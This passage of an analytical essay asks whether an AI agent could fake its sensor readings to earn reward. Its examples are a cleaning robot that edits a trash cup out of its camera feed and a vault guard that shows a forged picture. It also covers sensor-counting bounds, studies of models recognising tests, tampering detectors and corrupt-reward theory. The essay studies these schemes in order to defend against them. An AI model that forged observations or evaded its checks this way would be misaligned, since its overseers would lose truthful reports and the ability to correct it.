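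The robot could in principle store every picture. The first six steps involve 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,110 pictures, or about 341 gigabytes. But each further step multiplies the total by about ten, so twelve steps would take about 341 million gigabytes. A robot that wants to produce false observations for an afternoon therefore can't rely on stored pictures.

This count assumes that every sequence of actions leads to a different picture. In an office where nothing moves, the picture depends only on the camera's position and direction. With 100 tiles and four directions, 400 pictures, or 123 megabytes, would be enough. The number of possible actions is therefore by itself a poor guide to how much data the forgery requires.

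Faking the observations takes much more work if the overseer can also change things. Ten objects that can each stand on any of the 100 tiles have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible arrangements, so the robot would need a simulation that computes how the scene responds to each action. The complexity of the world then begins to matter, because a world with more interactions takes more work to simulate.

A weak simulation can produce pictures that each look plausible and still be exposed by a second look. Oasis, an early example of a generated game, was released in 2024 by the companies Decart and Etched and imitated the game Minecraft by generating each picture from the one before. Willison (2024) noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the surroundings with a new world. A player could therefore expose the fake by looking at the ground and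 back up.

The office's reward program never asks for another angle, so a recording is still enough to fool it.

### Editing the real scene

An agent can often avoid building a simulation even when the checker is active. The box that Ring and Orseau describe receives the true observation first, so it can change one detail and pass on the rest.

Suppose a paper cup on the floor covers 400 pixels (20 by 20), or 0.13% of the picture. The robot can hide it by copying nearby floor over those pixels, which replaces 96,000 of the video's nearly 74 million bits per second. The picture still shows the correct time on the clock and people walking through the room, because the camera is still filming them. If the overseer turns the camera away and back, the box receives the new view and removes the cup again. The robot can use a copy of the reward program to find the litter to erase.

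Description length captures the saving. Let K(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y when it has x as an input. The edited picture d(oᵉ) then satisfies

K(d(oᵉ) | oᵉ) ≤ K(d) + c,

where oᵉ is the true picture and c is again a small constant. However much detail the office contains, the robot only has to supply the editing rule. The real world does the rendering.

Editing gets harder as the false version moves further from the truth. If the robot stops cleaning and 300 cups accumulate, the edits cover up to 39% of the picture. The overseer would then see people step around cups that have been edited out, or bend down and pick up nothing. The robot would have to change their movements too, which brings it closer to simulating the office. Forgery therefore keeps getting harder for an agent that neglects its task for long enough, even if the office never becomes more complex.

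A single cup has effects outside the 400 pixels it occupies. It casts a shadow, it may appear in a window, and it adds a few grams to the bin if somebody throws it away. (Whether sensors such as a bin scale provide separate evidence depends on how they fail together.) Complexity makes the edit harder only where the cup should have left a trace and someone looks for it. Adding moving parts to the office makes the edit no harder if none of them interact with the cup.

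How much the robot must fake also depends on what it knows about the overseer. Suppose the cup has ten visible effects and the overseer examines two of them. If the robot knows which two, it only has to fake those. Otherwise it has to fake all ten or risk being caught. The overseer can therefore make forgery considerably harder by choosing at random which effects to examine, without examining any more of them.

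### The cost of simulating everything

In the most extreme case, the fake has to withstand every possible measurement. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) estimates how much energy this would take if our universe were a computer program, as the simulation hypothesis proposes.

The calculation has two steps. The first uses a limit from black hole physics on how much information a region can hold:

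I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the information in bits, E is the region's total energy, including its mass, R is the region's radius, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. The second step multiplies I by kT ln 2, the least energy a computer must release to erase one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Vazza sets T to 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the background radiation in space. One erg is a ten-millionth of a joule.

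| Simulation | Finest detail (cm) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (erg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁹ |
| Earth, reduced detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10³⁵ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ erg, so it couldn't power a full simulation of a universe like itself. Just setting up a full simulation of the Earth would need about as much energy as all the stars in a typical globular cluster would release if they were converted into energy, and every time step would need roughly the same amount again.

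The third case is much cheaper to set up, at about two minutes of the Sun's output. Its level of detail comes from neutrinos, particles that can cross the whole planet. The most energetic one detected so far has a wavelength of about 10⁻²¹ cm, and Vazza argues that a coarser simulation would contradict the observation. The obstacle here is speed. Even if the simulator used a black hole as the fastest computer that physics allows, one simulated second would take between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3.0 × 10¹⁵ seconds. That is roughly 1.3 million to 95 million years. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which doesn't match its own number of seconds.)

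These results depend heavily on how much detail the simulation has to contain. Vazza also tries a time step of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval measured in a laboratory, instead of the 4 × 10⁻³² seconds that the neutrino implies. Simulating one second then takes a few hours at most instead of millions of years, although running the simulation in real time would still take as much power as a bright quasar or a collision between clusters of galaxies. The information limit is the most that a region could hold, and a description of what happens there may be far shorter. Vazza acknowledges this, and in earlier work described the large-scale evolution of the visible universe in roughly 10¹⁷ bits. But he considers it implausible that an error-free simulation across all scales could shorten the description by more than a few orders of magnitude.

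Bostrom (2003), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, had already answered the argument that a simulation would need too many resources. A simulation of human experience needs only enough detail that the people inside it don't notice irregularities. The simulator can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic detail when somebody uses a microscope. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an essay accompanying Edge and Brown's (2026) published commentary on Vazza's paper, compares this to a video game that draws a wall without computing its molecules.

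Vazza concedes that simulating one person's experience poses no obvious problem for computing. But he objects that several people who share a consistent world and do physical experiments would quickly force the simulator to go back to modeling the planet in detail. The essay replies that he asserts this without demonstrating it, since a simulator needs to be consistent only where somebody is looking.

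The essay doesn't calculate how much its alternative would require either. It cites an estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits per second, which would be 36,000 bits in an hour of watching the office. This is a good reason to think an overseer checks very little of the scene. But the overseer can choose what to look at, so a simulator has to be able to produce any part of the scene on demand.

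Some checks do force a simulator to do a lot of computation. Bostrom makes an exception for systems, such as computers, that people deliberately build to turn unobserved microscopic processes into results they can verify. Suppose an overseer multiplies two very large prime numbers and has a computer in the scene recover them from the product. Checking the answer takes a single multiplication, but finding it can take enormous computation. A simulated computer can't produce the right answer unless the simulator does that computation. Quantum experiments could be even more demanding. Schneider (2024), in *Illusory world skepticism*, notes that the resources an ordinary computer needs to simulate a quantum system grow exponentially with the system's size. In the general case, describing 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰.

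None of this is much of an obstacle to an agent that edits real observations. The real computer finds the prime factors and the real particles behave as they should, so the box can pass both results through while it hides the cup. Vazza's figures are strong evidence that no agent could replace the whole world for observers who can test everything, but they have little bearing on a robot that has to satisfy one overseer and one camera.

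Schneider distinguishes simulations that aim to copy something accurately from simulations built to deceive, whose designer may choose laws of nature quite unlike the real ones. That freedom would also make a replacement easier to build. Different laws would fool an agent that has spent its whole existence inside the simulation and so has nothing to compare it with, but an overseer who worked in the real office last week can compare the simulation with what they remember.

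### Generated worlds

World models, AI systems that generate an explorable world frame by frame, are the nearest existing tools to a machine that replaces a scene and responds to the viewer. Google DeepMind announced one in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) described worlds that a user could move through at 24 frames per second and that stayed consistent for "a few minutes". TechSpot, reporting on a later talk by Google, said they stayed consistent for around a minute.

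Its successor, Genie 4, came out as a research preview on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That agrees with TechSpot's figure and suggests the original "few minutes" was generous. All these numbers come from the developer, and only selected testers had access to Genie 4 at launch, so outsiders have had little chance to check them.

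A two-minute forgery would cover only 1/240 of an eight-hour working day. An overseer could expose it by memorising a corner of the office and checking it again later that day. SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports DeepMind's warning that details and objects can drift in longer simulations, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around. Limited memory is a likely cause. The Decoder reported that Genie 3 used up to a minute of earlier detail to generate each picture, so anything out of view for longer would have to be reinvented.

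A conventional game engine doesn't drift, because it stores the position of every object and can draw the same room a year later. Drift is therefore a limitation of the current method of generating worlds, and it doesn't show that every long simulation must become inconsistent.

Consistency is also an easier test to pass than accuracy. A generated office can stay the same for two minutes without matching the real one. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that Genie 3 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, and that readable text often appears only if the user's description includes it. An overseer who knows the building could check for a fake by looking for the name on a door.

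Still, false observations are getting easier to produce. In 2024, Oasis lost track of its world when the player looked away, but two years later a generated scene could stay consistent for two minutes. Genie 4 also lets a user change the weather or add a person by typing a request while the scene is running, and a second model monitors the images to keep events coherent. A robot would have to edit a live camera feed rather than a generated world, but this is easier in one respect because the camera supplies a consistent background for as long as it runs.

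### Recognising an artificial setting

Researchers regularly place language models in artificial situations and can measure whether the models detect this, which provides evidence about how easily false observations can be recognized. This evidence matters for an agent whose reward depends on its own beliefs, because such an agent checks observations against its own model of the world. It also matters for overseers who use language models to review records of an agent's work.

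*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the average of its answers was the transcript's score. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well for one could work poorly for another.

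They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. According to Li and colleagues, scores on an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts where a model acted as an agent. The two benchmarks use different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress directly.

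A score of 0.89 is well above chance, but a model with that score couldn't be confident about any single case. Under standard statistical assumptions, it corresponds to recognising about 80% of tests while mistaking about 20% of real interactions for tests. If one interaction in a hundred is a test, only about 4% of the interactions flagged as tests would be tests. A checker with this accuracy would do better to accumulate evidence over many interactions than to trust a single flag.

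These results suggest that artificial settings contain signs that they are artificial, which supports the view that convincing fakes are hard to make. But most of the test transcripts weren't serious attempts at deception. Three quarters were chat-style tests, many of them short questions and answers, and an exam question is much easier to recognise than a doctored picture of an office. Asking the question directly also gives the models a hint. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly.

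Models sometimes notice without prompting that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed such suspicions more often as training went on, with the rate rising from 20% to 80%. These figures could be too low, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

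Tests based on realistic work gave less consistent results. GPT-5.4 was asked about transcripts from two benchmarks, a small version of the coding test SWE-bench and a collection of professional tasks. When the question was about motive, it almost never said that the purpose was to measure a model, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it said "test" at least 89% of the time. The realistic material apparently hid one sign of artificiality and left another. An edited scene should work in roughly the same way, since the outcome depends on whether the checker asks about the part that the forger changed.

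The study also includes something close to an editing experiment. All the judges found conversations with Claude models more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the identity of the model that wrote the transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. Li and colleagues tried to remove this effect by deleting the end of each conversation and having the judging model rewrite it. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the writer's identity explained between 8% and 11% of the variation. A writing style runs through the whole conversation, so it remained in the messages they hadn't replaced, whereas a robot can erase a cup from a picture by changing only the patch that shows it.

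## When many sensors expose tampering and when they do not

If the camera shows a clean floor but the bin scale and the dust meter indicate litter, at least one reading is wrong. What else can be learned from comparing them depends on how many instruments the robot can falsify, and in simple cases counting them is enough to work it out.

### Counting thermometers

Suppose n accurate thermometers hang in one room and an agent can falsify at most q of them. The room is at 16 degrees, and the agent wants the readings to show 21. If q is less than n, at least one thermometer still reads 16, so the readings disagree and reveal the tampering.

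The defender can't always recover the true temperature from readings that disagree. If the true temperature is 16 but four of five thermometers are forged to read 21, a majority vote gives 21. To guarantee recovering the true value when up to q of n thermometers are forged, the defender needs n ≥ 2q + 1. At least q + 1 thermometers are then honest and at most q are forged, so only the true temperature can get q + 1 votes. Five thermometers therefore tolerate two forgeries. Four tolerate only one, because if two read 16 and two read 21, the defender can't tell which pair is forged.

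Both guarantees depend on q, which the defender has to assume because the readings don't reveal it. If the agent adds five degrees in the program that logs all the thermometers, every reading is 21 and nothing looks wrong. So n should be the number of instruments the agent would have to falsify separately, which may be far smaller than the number installed.

To deter tampering, detection must also reduce the agent's reward. If the reward program takes a majority vote of the thermometers, the agent gains by forging most of the readings, even if one accurate thermometer disagrees. If the program withholds the reward whenever the readings disagree, the agent gains nothing by forging only some of them, but a single broken thermometer also blocks the reward for honest work.

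### Sensors in a changing system

Unlike the thermometers, most instruments in an office measure different things. A building may have hundreds of sensors, of which perhaps three respond to litter. The others, such as the smoke detectors and the scale in the lift, don't help expose tampering with those three, however many there are. But a sensor that doesn't respond to a fact now may respond to its consequences later.

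Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, work out the counting condition for systems that change over time. They describe the system by a list of numbers x, its state, and model it with two equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The matrix A determines how the state changes from one step to the next, and C determines what each sensor would read without tampering. The attacker adds e to the readings, where e is zero for an untampered sensor and can be any number for a falsified one. The defender knows A and C, receives the readings y for T steps, and wants to work out the starting state. The attacker controls at most q sensors, the same ones throughout.

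A sensor "responds" to the difference between two starting states if its honest readings would differ between them at some step. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the defender can always recover the state if, for every pair of different starting states, more than 2q sensors respond to the difference. Otherwise, there are attacks the defender can't undo.

To see why, suppose only 2q sensors respond to the difference between a clean office and a dirty one. In the dirty office, the attacker makes q of them read "clean" and the other q honestly read "dirty". In the clean office, the attacker could leave the first q alone and make the other q read "dirty". The readings are identical, so no method of analysis can separate the two cases. Another way to state the condition is that the remaining sensors must still determine the state after the defender removes any 2q of them. By the same reasoning,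 more than q responding sensors are enough to detect that a misleading forgery has taken place, without identifying it. (The 2q condition also turns up when an agent learns from rewards that may be corrupt.)

A rubbish trolley rolling down a corridor at constant speed is a simple example. Its state is its position and speed. If five sensors all measure position, two successive readings from any one of them also give the speed, so after two steps each sensor can distinguish any two different states. The defender can then tolerate two forged sensors. If two of the position sensors are replaced with speed sensors, only the three remaining position sensors can distinguish trolleys that start in different places and roll at the same speed. The defender can then tolerate only one forged sensor, even though there are still five sensors in total.

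Suppose a motor then starts pulling the trolley back towards the middle of the corridor, more strongly the further away it is. A different position now leads to a different speed one step later, so the speed sensors respond too, and the defender can again tolerate two forgeries. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a designer has full control over a system's behaviour, a suitable feedback rule can raise the number of tolerable forgeries to the maximum, while leaving the designer almost free to choose how the system settles. But in the arrangement they describe, the local controller receives uncorrupted information about the state, so some channel must already be free of tampering.

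The best argument that complexity prevents tampering is probably that an agent has to falsify more sensors to hide it. When the parts of a world affect one another, a sensor on one part provides evidence about the others.

The number of forged sensors the defender can tolerate is always less than half the total. For almost all choices of A and C, the defender can tolerate as many as that limit allows, but the trolley with two speed sensors is an exception, and systems whose sensors each measure a single quantity can easily be exceptions too. Waiting longer stops helping once the number of steps equals the number of quantities in the state. The result also assumes that the defender knows A exactly and that the readings contain no noise. More interactions make forgery harder to hide in principle, but they also make A harder to learn.

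Having many sensors also makes the calculations harder. The direct way to find out how many forgeries a system tolerates is to test it with each possible set of sensors removed, and 50 sensors have 2⁵⁰ possible sets, or about 10¹⁵. The best method for recovering the state looks for the smallest set of falsified sensors that would explain the readings, but no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead, but it works only under a stricter condition. The readings from a large system could therefore contain enough information to expose a forgery even if the defender has no practical way to find it.

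### Noisy readings and shared errors

Real sensors also disagree by accident. If three sensors are each right 90% of the time about whether there is litter, and their errors are independent, they all agree only 73% of the time. A checker that treated every disagreement as tampering would wrongly flag an honest robot in 27% of its checks, so it needs to weigh the readings instead.

Suppose the camera shows a clean floor but all three of these sensors report litter. Each sensor is nine times as likely to report litter when there is some (90%) as when there is none (10%), so the three reports multiply the odds of litter by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. If the checker was 99% sure that the floor was clean, the odds of litter rise from 1:99 to 729:99, and the checker should now be about 88% sure that there is litter.

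The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Imagine that, with probability c, all three sensors repeat one common reading, which is itself right 90% of the time. Otherwise they err independently, as before. The three reports then multiply the odds of litter by

(0.9c + 0.729(1 − c)) / (0.1c + 0.001(1 − c)).

| Chance of a common reading (c) | Factor from three reports of litter |
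|---|---|
| 0 | 729 |
| 1% | 367 |
| 10% | 68 |
| 50% | 16 |
| 100% | 9 |

A 1% chance of a shared reading halves the strength of the evidence, and a 10% chance removes more than nine tenths of it. Testing the sensors one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each is still right exactly 90% of the time.

Adding sensors doesn't fix this either. If there is a 10% chance that all the sensors repeat a common reading, twenty unanimous reports of litter multiply the odds that there is litter by only about 20, which is less than three unanimous reports do. Twenty sensors that err independently would all report litter only 12% of the time when there is some, so unanimity among that many suggests they are repeating a common reading, which is no stronger evidence than one sensor's report.

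A similar limit applies when the checker has to decide whether to believe sensors that all report a clean floor. Suppose that when the floor is dirty, there is a 1% chance that the robot has falsified every sensor. A unanimous report of a clean floor is then at most 100 times as likely when the floor is clean as when it is dirty, however many sensors there are. The checker can raise that limit only by making it less likely that the robot falsifies every sensor.

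The guarantee that many sensors will expose tampering therefore depends on whether their errors are independent and how many the agent can reach. A complex world may help with both. For example, the tenants can smell old food and the recycling company weighs what it collects, and neither depends on the office network. But in a complex world, the readings of a thousand sensors can also pass through one server, where a single change falsifies them all.

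### The Volkswagen diesels

Emissions tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars misled people for years. US regulators tested exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a fixed schedule. From model year 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test from inputs such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015 and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

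The laboratory's instruments correctly showed that the gas coming out of the exhaust pipe was clean. The software changed how these measurements related to the cars' pollution in normal use, which was what the regulators wanted to know. It didn't falsify any particular sensor, so ten more instruments on the same pipe would have agreed with the first, and all the laboratory's instruments together counted as one in the counting bounds.

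Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. A diesel from another manufacturer mostly stayed within the limit, which made it less likely that the road test was at fault.

As with the four thermometers, the disagreement showed that something was wrong but not what. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair. Regulators kept testing and made clear they wouldn't approve the next year's diesels without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests became public.

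The Volkswagen case supports both sides of the argument about complexity. The software could recognise a laboratory because a laboratory is much simpler than a road, and Volkswagen couldn't make the cars pass on every road without actually cleaning up the exhaust. But the deception lasted for years while Volkswagen sold the cars, even though road tests could have exposed it from the time the first ones went on sale. An environment with many possible checks exposes tampering only after somebody carries out the right one.

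### When every sensor agrees

All these methods need at least one genuine reading that contradicts the forged ones. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to get AI systems to report what they know, considers the case where there is none. Its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, introduced the problem using an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

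An AI system guards the vault by predicting what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carrying out a sequence for which the predicted pictures show the diamond in place. Some of these sequences stop a thief, but others let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. If faking the picture is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to find a fake. The system's model may correctly represent that the diamond is gone, but the people see only the pictures.

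Training the system to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" may not expose tampering, because two different rules would fit the training data. The system could report what its own model represents about the diamond, or it could predict what a person would conclude from the cameras and report that. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, and in those cases the two rules give the same answer. The rules give different answers when the tampering is too good for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters.

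Adding sensors makes that point harder to reach. One proposal is to hide some of them. The designers install extra cameras or microphones, never ask the system to predict their readings, and show the readings to the people who supply the training answers. This would catch tampering that fools only the original cameras.

The center objects that the system could then learn a slightly better version of the wrong rule, one that predicts all the sensors' readings and reports what a person would conclude from them. If the system can already predict a room in enough detail to forecast what one camera will record, it may need little extra computation to do the same for a microphone. It might detect the hidden sensors or infer their positions from the designers' past habits. Even if it is uncertain whether there is a microphone in the corner, it can calculate what one would record and allow for that.

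Designers have an advantage because they control the training data. If they collect all of it before installing the new sensors, it contains no evidence of those particular sensors. The center replies that it is hard to keep a capable system ignorant of whole kinds of sensor. A system that knows a lot about human civilisation will know that people can build microphones, and it could be cautious enough to assume that any plausible sensor might be present.

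Another proposal is to place real sensors at random and train the system to predict any sensor's reading from its description. People could then ask about thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But every description in the training data referred to a real sensor, so it is unclear what the system would predict when it has information that a sensor doesn't exist. The agent might also look for sensors and falsify every one it finds. The correct answer to "What would a camera here have shown?" might then be a forged picture, since the agent would have found that camera too.

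People could also ask a second AI system afterwards to design an experiment that would reveal any tampering. But that system might design one that creates suspicious results even in an untouched vault. The center considers whether the experiment's length could separate the two cases, assuming that revealing real tampering takes fewer steps than creating false signs of it. Suppose creating false signs takes 50 steps. A quick fake that took the agent 200 steps to set up might take ten steps to expose, so the test would catch it. An elaborate fake that took 1,100 steps to set up might take 100 steps to expose, so the test would miss the more thorough tampering.

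These are arguments that each proposal *could* fail, and the center says it isn't estimating how likely the failures are. Some of its cases are extreme, such as a swarm of tiny machines that replace everything in the room with replicas and imitate the results of any experiment. The argument is most convincing for a system that is much better than its overseers at predicting the consequences of its actions. It has little bearing on a simple floor-cleaning robot that has no model of its dust meter.

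### Repeating a check that shares the same flaw

A later argument from the center uses prime numbers to illustrate a more basic problem. To check whether a number n is prime, the Fermat test picks a smaller number a, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail after a try or two. For example, 15 fails with a = 2 because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2.

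The number 561 isn't prime, since it equals 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes the test for every value of a. It passes because subtracting one from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Mathematicians call such numbers Carmichael numbers. Each value of a is like an additional sensor, and all of them give the wrong result for 561 because they share a flaw.

A different kind of test immediately shows that 561 isn't prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² = 4,489 by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have squares that leave a remainder of 1. As with the road test, one check of a different kind is more useful here than hundreds of repetitions of the first.

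An AI system might learn only the equivalent of the Fermat test. It would predict good readings for honest plans and for certain kinds of tampering, without any efficient way to tell the two apart. Training it to answer questions honestly wouldn't help, because it couldn't learn the answer, and examining its internal workings wouldn't help either. This is conceivable, since people knew the Fermat test long before they found reliable and efficient alternatives.

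It is unknown whether this ever arises. The center had no example of two clearly different causes of the same result that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently. Even primes and Carmichael numbers are not an example, because better tests distinguish them. Still, the center gave only about a 20% chance that some general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

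If there is no such principle, designers can still try to make the sensors so robust that doing the task is easier than faking it. The center sees real advantages for the defender. Other AI systems could help build the sensors and test them by attacking them, and people could reject a plan on any sign of tampering without having to prove it. It also argues that it would be strange for a modern rebellion to succeed without leaving a trace. But if a "sensor reading" just means whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an agent that controls the data centre can remove the traces. The office thermometers had the same weakness when they shared a logger.

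### Training a detector on failed attempts

An agent that tries to falsify several sensors may succeed with only some of them. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested whether these partial failures could help expose cases where every sensor was falsified. They created four text datasets, in which each text describes a situation where several measurements indicate whether some outcome has occurred.

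Every collection has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. There, all the measurements can be positive because the outcome really occurred (a real positive) or because of tampering (a fake positive). The detector never sees the true answers during training. Its performance is measured by AUROC, which was used earlier for recognising tests. Here, AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen real positive higher than a randomly chosen fake one.

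The simplest collection turns the diamond-in-the-vault example into short computer programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and two pieces of code, the "protector" and the "robber", then make changes. Three measurements check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the protector alters the shine and description checks so that they always return the results a diamond would give, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock.

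| Collection | Question | Measurements | How well detectors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | Shine, hardness and printed description | Best reported score of 0.93, well above simple methods |
| Stories | Has an AI in a story really earned its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Above simple methods, but far from perfect |
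| Text changes | Did a text meet a particular condition for rewriting it? | Whether the new text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Somewhat above simple methods |
| Programs | Is a function correct? | Whether it passes each of 5 to 10 tests | No better than simple methods |

The most successful approach overall starts with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. Researchers then train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to distinguish trusted examples, where nobody tampered, from untrusted examples where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with at least one measurement. The researchers hope the probe learns how the model represents tampering and so also detects it when all the measurements agree.

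On the diamond programs, this probe scored 0.93. Another probe, which scored 0.91, was trained to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fakes look stranger than genuine cases. A third method scored 0.89. It trained the model further but left out untrusted positives when teaching it to predict whether all the measurements would be positive.

Roger and colleagues also tried, without using the true answers, to set a cut-off that would let through 5% of the fakes. The first two methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%. Performance was similar for tampering actions that hadn't appeared in training, which is encouraging because a defender can't list every such action in advance, but these new actions came from the same hand-written collection. The paper is inconsistent about how close its methods came to a probe trained on the true answers. One passage says that none came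 close, while the summary says that four did.

The stories were harder. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect, so the model had the necessary information, but no detector did almost as well. Some simple methods scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real cases.

No method beat the simplest ones on the programs. An ordinary bug often makes a function pass some tests and fail others, so disagreement between tests is poor evidence of tampering and gives the probe nothing reliable to learn from. For example, a function that should add two numbers but returns twice the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but fails when the numbers differ, even though no one has tampered with anything. The rewritten texts have the same problem. Roger and colleagues consider both collections less realistic for this reason, though they can't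 tell whether the failures come from the collections or from the methods. The models were also worse at predicting the measurements. When they predicted whether all measurements would be positive, their AUROC was 0.80 on the programs and 0.93 on the diamonds.

A larger limitation of the experiment is that nobody was trying to evade the detectors. The researchers wrote the tampering into fixed collections of text, whereas an agent trained against a detector would have reason to avoid whatever the detector recognises. It would also have reason to avoid half-successful forgeries, leaving fewer of the disagreements that the best probe learns from. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could produce partial tampering on purpose, or that designers could train a copy of the agent to do so in a safer setting.

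*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a follow-up by the Redwood team, compares detecting tampering to training a strong model on answers from a weaker one, which OpenAI researchers had studied. It argues that detecting tampering is more likely to work than solving that general problem, though a general solution would be more valuable. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) more directly addresses the problem that several rules can fit the same training data. Its method looks for rules that disagree on new cases, so that people can choose between them. In the vault, one rule could track the diamond and another the pictures of it.

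Even a perfect detector would cover only some of what people care about. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant and could fake the plant's output by hacking the electricity meters, or by buying electricity and selling it on. Those are concrete events that show up quickly and that several instruments can measure. The quality of an AI system's research is much harder to measure if people can recognise good research only once it is finished. Measurements also arrive after the action, so if a single action could do irreversible damage, the overseers would have to rely on predicted measurements, and would need both the predictions and the detector to be right before the AI system acted.

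## What can be learned from rewards that may be corrupt

An overseer who compares sensors stands outside the agent, but an agent that learns from reward can have the same problem. Suppose its designers build it to pursue the reward they meant to give, and to treat the reported number only as evidence. It would then have to work out from experience which reports to believe. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved that no agent can do this in general, however large its world is, and then found conditions under which it can. (The paper is separate from the 2021 work on causal influence diagrams, which shares its first author.)

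### One world with two reward functions

The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, and adds a second reward function. A corrupt reward process has four parts:

- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a true reward function Ṙ, which gives each state a reward between 0 and 1;
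- a corruption function C, which turns the true reward of a state into the reward the agent observes there.

The observed reward is therefore

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In an uncorrupted state, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns every true reward there into 1. The definition covers bugs, broken sensors and deliberate tampering because it describes only how the observed reward differs from the true reward.

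Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of what an agent that knew from the start which world it was in would collect. Its worst-case regret is its largest regret across all the worlds it has to allow for.

Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns an agent that can rule nothing out. Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and the class of possible worlds, M, includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for any policy π, starting state s₀ and number of steps t,

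Reg(M, π, s₀, t) ≥ ½ × max Reg(M, π̌, s₀, t),

where the maximum is over all policies π̌. In other words, the best possible policy can at most halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs every world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of each state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function turns its input x into 1 − x and then applies C_s. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. But a step that earns a true reward of 0.8 in one world earns 0.2 in the other, so the agent's true rewards over t steps in the two worlds add up to t.

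The bound follows from this. Let B be the highest total any policy can earn in the original world and W the lowest. The highest total in the mirror world is then t − W. The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to B + (t − W) − t, or B − W, so at least one is (B − W)/2 or more. The worst policy's regret in the original world is B − W, and choosing the original world to make B − W as large as possible gives the theorem.

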